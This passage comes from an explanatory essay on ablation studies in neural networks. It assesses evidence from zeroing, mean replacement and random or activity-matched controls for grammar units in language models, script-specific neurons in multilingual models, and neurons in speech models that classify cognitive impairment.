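The researchers zeroed units because mean replacement did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks. A likely reason is that these networks use ReLUs, so a unit's average may be a value it rarely produces. Mean replacement often does less damage than zeroing, but this result is a good reason to check.

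Morcos and colleagues found that digit networks trained with dropout on shuffled labels kept nearly all their training accuracy until about the same fraction of units had been zeroed as dropout had switched off during training. Accuracy then fell quickly. They suggest that a network can become robust to dropout by copying information into other units, but that training doesn't encourage more copies than this requires. A test that disrupts only 5% of the units in a network trained with 20% dropout might therefore find no damage even if the information in those units is essential.

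### Damage to individual classes

Average loss or accuracy can also hide severe damage to one class. Suppose zeroing a unit reduces accuracy on one ImageNet class from 80% to zero and has no other effect. With 1,000 equally common classes, overall accuracy falls by 0.08 percentage points. The same damage to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes would lower overall accuracy by 8 points, which would be hard to miss. Averaging could therefore explain much more of the ImageNet result than of the other two.

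Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured accuracy class by class. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much removing it affected overall accuracy. However, removing a single unit could substantially reduce accuracy on particular classes, and selectivity predicted those losses much better.

These findings are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues because a unit can be necessary for recognising one kind of object without being necessary for classifying photographs in general.

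Restoring selective units can also fail to repair a fault. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* identifies neurons in a pretrained vision model that respond to speckle, a grainy corruption of the image. In an experiment with six control sets, restoring 36 of these neurons to their activations on the clean image did not improve the model's reconstruction of the scene. Because the experiment restored activations instead of disrupting them, it provides evidence about sufficiency, not necessity.

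### Grammar units in seven language models

Comparisons of selected and random units in language models mostly use zeroing or replacement. The multimodal aphasia study added noise to both groups, but it compared how well the resulting errors matched those of patients, not how far accuracy fell. A follow-up, *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026), again adds noise to a share of the units in each layer, to test whether the model and patients struggle with the same pictures.

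Several of the language studies borrow their selection method from brain imaging, where researchers locate a region by comparing the brain's responses to two kinds of stimulus. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) selected the units that best distinguished sentences from lists of non-words. Disabling these units harmed language performance more than disabling an equal number of units not selective for language. This supports the claim that the selected units matter more to language, but it doesn't show which parts of language they serve.

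Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, applied the method to 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each phenomenon, they used 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

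A "unit" in this study was one position in the list of numbers that a layer passes to the next. GPT2-XL, the smallest model, has 48 layers with 1,600 positions each, or 76,800 units. For each unit, the researchers compared the absolute value of its activation at the end of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They ranked the units by *t*-statistic, which is the difference in averages divided by its standard error, and selected the top 1% across all layers.

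They selected the units on half of the sentence pairs and measured accuracy on the other half. For the zeroing controls, they drew four random sets of the same size, without matching them by layer or activation. The table gives the average fall in accuracy over all phenomena and models.

| Intervention | Share of units | Fall, selected units (points) | Fall, random units (points) | Difference (points) |
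|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| Zeroing | 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| Zeroing | 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| Mean replacement | 1% | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

Zeroing 5% of the units does considerable damage whichever units are chosen, so the difference between the groups shrinks. A researcher who tested only at this severity might conclude that the selection method had found little of interest.

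The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Zeroing the top 1% lowered accuracy by 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, but by only 0.76 in DeepSeek. The five models other than Gemma and Mistral lost 3.9 points on average. Later layers may compensate for the damage better in some models than in others. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) compares zeroing grammar neurons with zeroing five random sets on the same benchmark, and describes such recovery from damage to early layers in some of its models.

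When Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the selection on separate halves of the data, between 63% and 95% of the selected units were the same, depending on the phenomenon. Zeroing these units did not harm performance significantly more on phenomena with more consistent units, so consistent selection did not guarantee that the units mattered.

### What a two-point difference supports

Mean replacement of the selected units did only 2.06 points more damage than mean replacement of random ones, about a third of the difference under zeroing. The difference shrank because mean replacement of random units did much more damage than zeroing them, while the damage from the selected units hardly changed.

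Kryvosheieva and colleagues correlated the damage from zeroing the selected units in each model with the damage from replacing their activations with the mean. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, 0.766 in Gemma, and 0.541 in GPT2-XL. The first five models had average activations close to zero, which makes the two interventions nearly identical.

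In those five models, mean replacement should also have nearly the same effect as zeroing on random units. If so, almost all the extra damage from random units came from Gemma and GPT2-XL. Average damage from random units across the seven models rose by 4.14 points, so it would have had to rise by an average of about 14.5 points in these two. This suggests that the small overall difference reflects something unusual about mean replacement in two models and is weak evidence about the other five.

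The replacement value may be responsible. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe it as the mean over all units in all layers, but also as the value that a unit typically takes for grammatical sentences. If they used one mean for every unit, many units would have received a value far from their own average, and this could have disrupted the network regardless of what information those units carried. Using a separate mean for each unit would avoid this problem.

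Even without this complication, an average difference of 2.06 points would be weak evidence about any particular model, because a difference of 14.4 points in one model and none in the other six would give the same average. The results support the broader claim that, on average, the selected units matter more for grammatical judgements than random units, since the difference was positive under both interventions and at all three set sizes. They don't establish that each set is necessary for its own phenomenon in each model. With four random sets, a randomisation test of a single set could not give a p-value below 0.2.

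It is also uncertain whether the units are specific to particular grammatical phenomena. The sets for different kinds of agreement, such as between subjects and verbs or between determiners and nouns, overlapped more with one another than with sets for other phenomena, but this does not show that the model needs the shared units specifically for agreement. In Gemma, one unit was in the sets for 52 of the 67 phenomena, so zeroing a set could damage grammar generally. A direct test would zero the agreement units and compare the damage to agreement with the damage to other phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that further interventions are needed to determine the role of the shared units.

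### Script and language neurons

Verma and colleagues studied neurons in the feed-forward blocks of multilingual models. They measured how often each neuron's activation was above zero in each language, converted these frequencies into shares that add up to 1, and calculated the entropy of the shares. A neuron that is active mainly in Hindi, for example, has low entropy. After discarding neurons that were rarely active in any language, they kept the 1% with the lowest entropy.

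They then repeated the selection on text with shuffled word order and on text converted from non-Latin scripts into the Latin alphabet. Shuffling left many of the selected neurons the same, but changing the script replaced most of them. The neurons therefore seem to track a language's written form more than its grammar.

To test whether these neurons were necessary, the researchers measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. They divided the perplexity after an intervention by the perplexity before it, so a ratio above 1 indicates damage. They compared each set of neurons with a random control set of equal size, testing both on 100 examples per language.

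The table gives the results of zeroing neurons on normal and shuffled text. The first figure in each cell is for the selected neurons and the second is for random ones.

| Language | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.12 / 0.95 | 0.93 / 0.99 | 3.05 / 0.31 |
| Hindi | 2.79 / 1.06 | 4.35 / 1.02 | 1.11 / 0.95 |
| French | 1.12 / 1.03 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 1.55 / 0.95 |
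| Chinese | 1.22 / 0.96 | 1.24 / 0.99 | 0.84 / 0.15 |

The clearest damage was to Hindi in the two Llama models. Some of the altered Hindi output mixed Devanagari and Latin letters within single words, which Verma and colleagues did not see when they zeroed random neurons as a control.

Other results do not fit the conclusion that these neurons are necessary. In Llama-3-8B, zeroing them slightly improved perplexity in English and French, and the French result was almost identical to the control. In Gemma, the difference for Hindi was not statistically significant.

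Gemma's controls also varied widely. Zeroing one random set of neurons reduced perplexity in Chinese to 0.15 times its original value, while zeroing another, the control for a different group of neurons, raised it to 3.15 times. With a spread this large, a single control set cannot establish the typical effect of zeroing random neurons. Zeroing the selected Chinese neurons looks damaging only in comparison with zeroing a random set that improved the model.

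The models' high perplexity before any neurons were zeroed may help explain these improvements. For English in Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the selected neurons raised perplexity by 272.3, or about 11.6%, which implies an original value of around 2,350. The same calculation gives about 280 for Gemma. Models of this size usually have a perplexity in the tens or lower on ordinary English prose, so the intact models seem to have been predicting the test text very badly, perhaps because of how the researchers presented it. Damage measured from such a poor baseline is hard to interpret, and an apparent improvement may mean little.

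Verma and colleagues used a different intervention for neurons grouped by their response to a change of script, replacing each activation with the neuron's average in another language. This removes the original signal and inserts a misleading one. Giving neurons specific to Hindi script their English averages lowered perplexity to 0.31 times its original value in Llama-3.2-1B but raised it to 7.74 times in Llama-3-8B. In the random controls, perplexity stayed close to its original value in both models.

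The researchers attribute the fall in perplexity to the smaller model switching to English, which it predicts more easily. That explanation works only if they measured perplexity on text the model generated. If they measured it on fixed Hindi text, a switch to English should have raised perplexity. Either way, the result shows that the output is sensitive to these neurons, but lower perplexity is not evidence that the model performs the task worse without them.

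Verma and colleagues conclude that the neurons least affected by changes in the text are the most important. The shuffling results partly support this, since altering neurons selected on both normal and shuffled text usually did more damage than altering those selected only on normal text. The script results mostly count against it. In the Llama models, altering neurons selected in both scripts had only a small effect, while altering those specific to the original script often had a large one. A neuron's importance therefore seems to depend on which kind of change it withstands.

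### Controls matched on activity

Zhao, Sun and colleagues used stronger controls in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) to study models that accept recorded speech. In each recording, a person described a standard picture, and the model had to classify the speaker as cognitively healthy or impaired. Depending on the test, the model received the recording, a transcript or both.

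The researchers recorded how often each feed-forward neuron was active for healthy and impaired speakers, using 15 recordings from each group that the model had classified correctly and confidently. They then selected one set of neurons that were more active for healthy speakers and another set that were more active for impaired speakers, each containing 0.5% of the neurons. Five of the eight models performed well enough for this analysis, which gave 24 sets across the different kinds of input.

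They zeroed each set of neurons on recordings of other people and compared the effect with that of zeroing 20 random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. Zeroing the "healthy" neurons should make the model answer "impaired" more often, and zeroing the "impaired" neurons should do the reverse. A set passed if zeroing it shifted the answers in the predicted direction and the effect differed significantly from the controls on both the probability of "impaired" and the log-odds between the two answers.

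Seven of the 24 sets passed. In the clearest case, zeroing the "healthy" neurons in Kimi-Audio changed 88% of its correct "healthy" answers to "impaired", compared with 16% when random neurons were zeroed. The other 17 sets failed even though the same method had selected them, so a clear difference in activity between two classes was not a reliable sign of influence.

The seven successes might still have reflected the neurons' general level of activity. To check this, Zhao and colleagues took the eight sets with the largest effects and drew 20 new controls for each, matched layer by layer on how often the neurons were active and on their average activation. Six of the eight passed this harder test, but this is not a fair estimate of how often the method succeeds, because the researchers had picked the sets with the largest effects. They did not match the controls on outgoing weights.

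The reported p-values depend partly on how the researchers modelled the controls. With 20 random sets, a test based only on rank could not give a p-value below 1/21, or about 0.048. The four strongest sets had corrected p-values of 0.002 or less, so the calculation must have used something besides rank, such as an assumption about the shape of the control distribution. The effect sizes for these four sets are more persuasive than their p-values. These sets shifted the log-odds by 1.6 to 2.6, while their random controls shifted them by no more than 0.17 on average.

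To check for redundancy, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes measuring how many of the identified neurons have a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the set. If more than about 30% do, the set may be only one of several that would have worked equally well. The paper also suggests drawing controls from these correlated outside neurons. If disrupting them does as much damage as disrupting the identified neurons, the selection has probably found part of a larger group.

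Zhao and colleagues tested specificity by asking the models to identify the speaker's gender. Zeroing the four strongest sets of neurons left the gender answers unchanged, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. But zeroing mostly changed how often the models answered "healthy" or "impaired", and had less effect on their ability to tell the two groups apart. These neurons therefore seem necessary for the models' usual balance of answers, but the result doesn't show that they are necessary for recognising impairment.

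In the same models, whether neurons carried information about impairment revealed little about how much they influenced the models' decisions. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the selected neurons' activations to distinguish healthy from impaired speakers. It ranked a randomly chosen impaired speaker above a randomly chosen healthy one 92% to 97% of the time, compared with 67% to 84% for the models' own answers. Classifiers trained on the same number of random neurons did about as well, and the selected neurons had at most a slight advantage when the classifier could use only a few. Yet zeroing some of the selected sets had changed the models' decisions far more than zeroing random sets.
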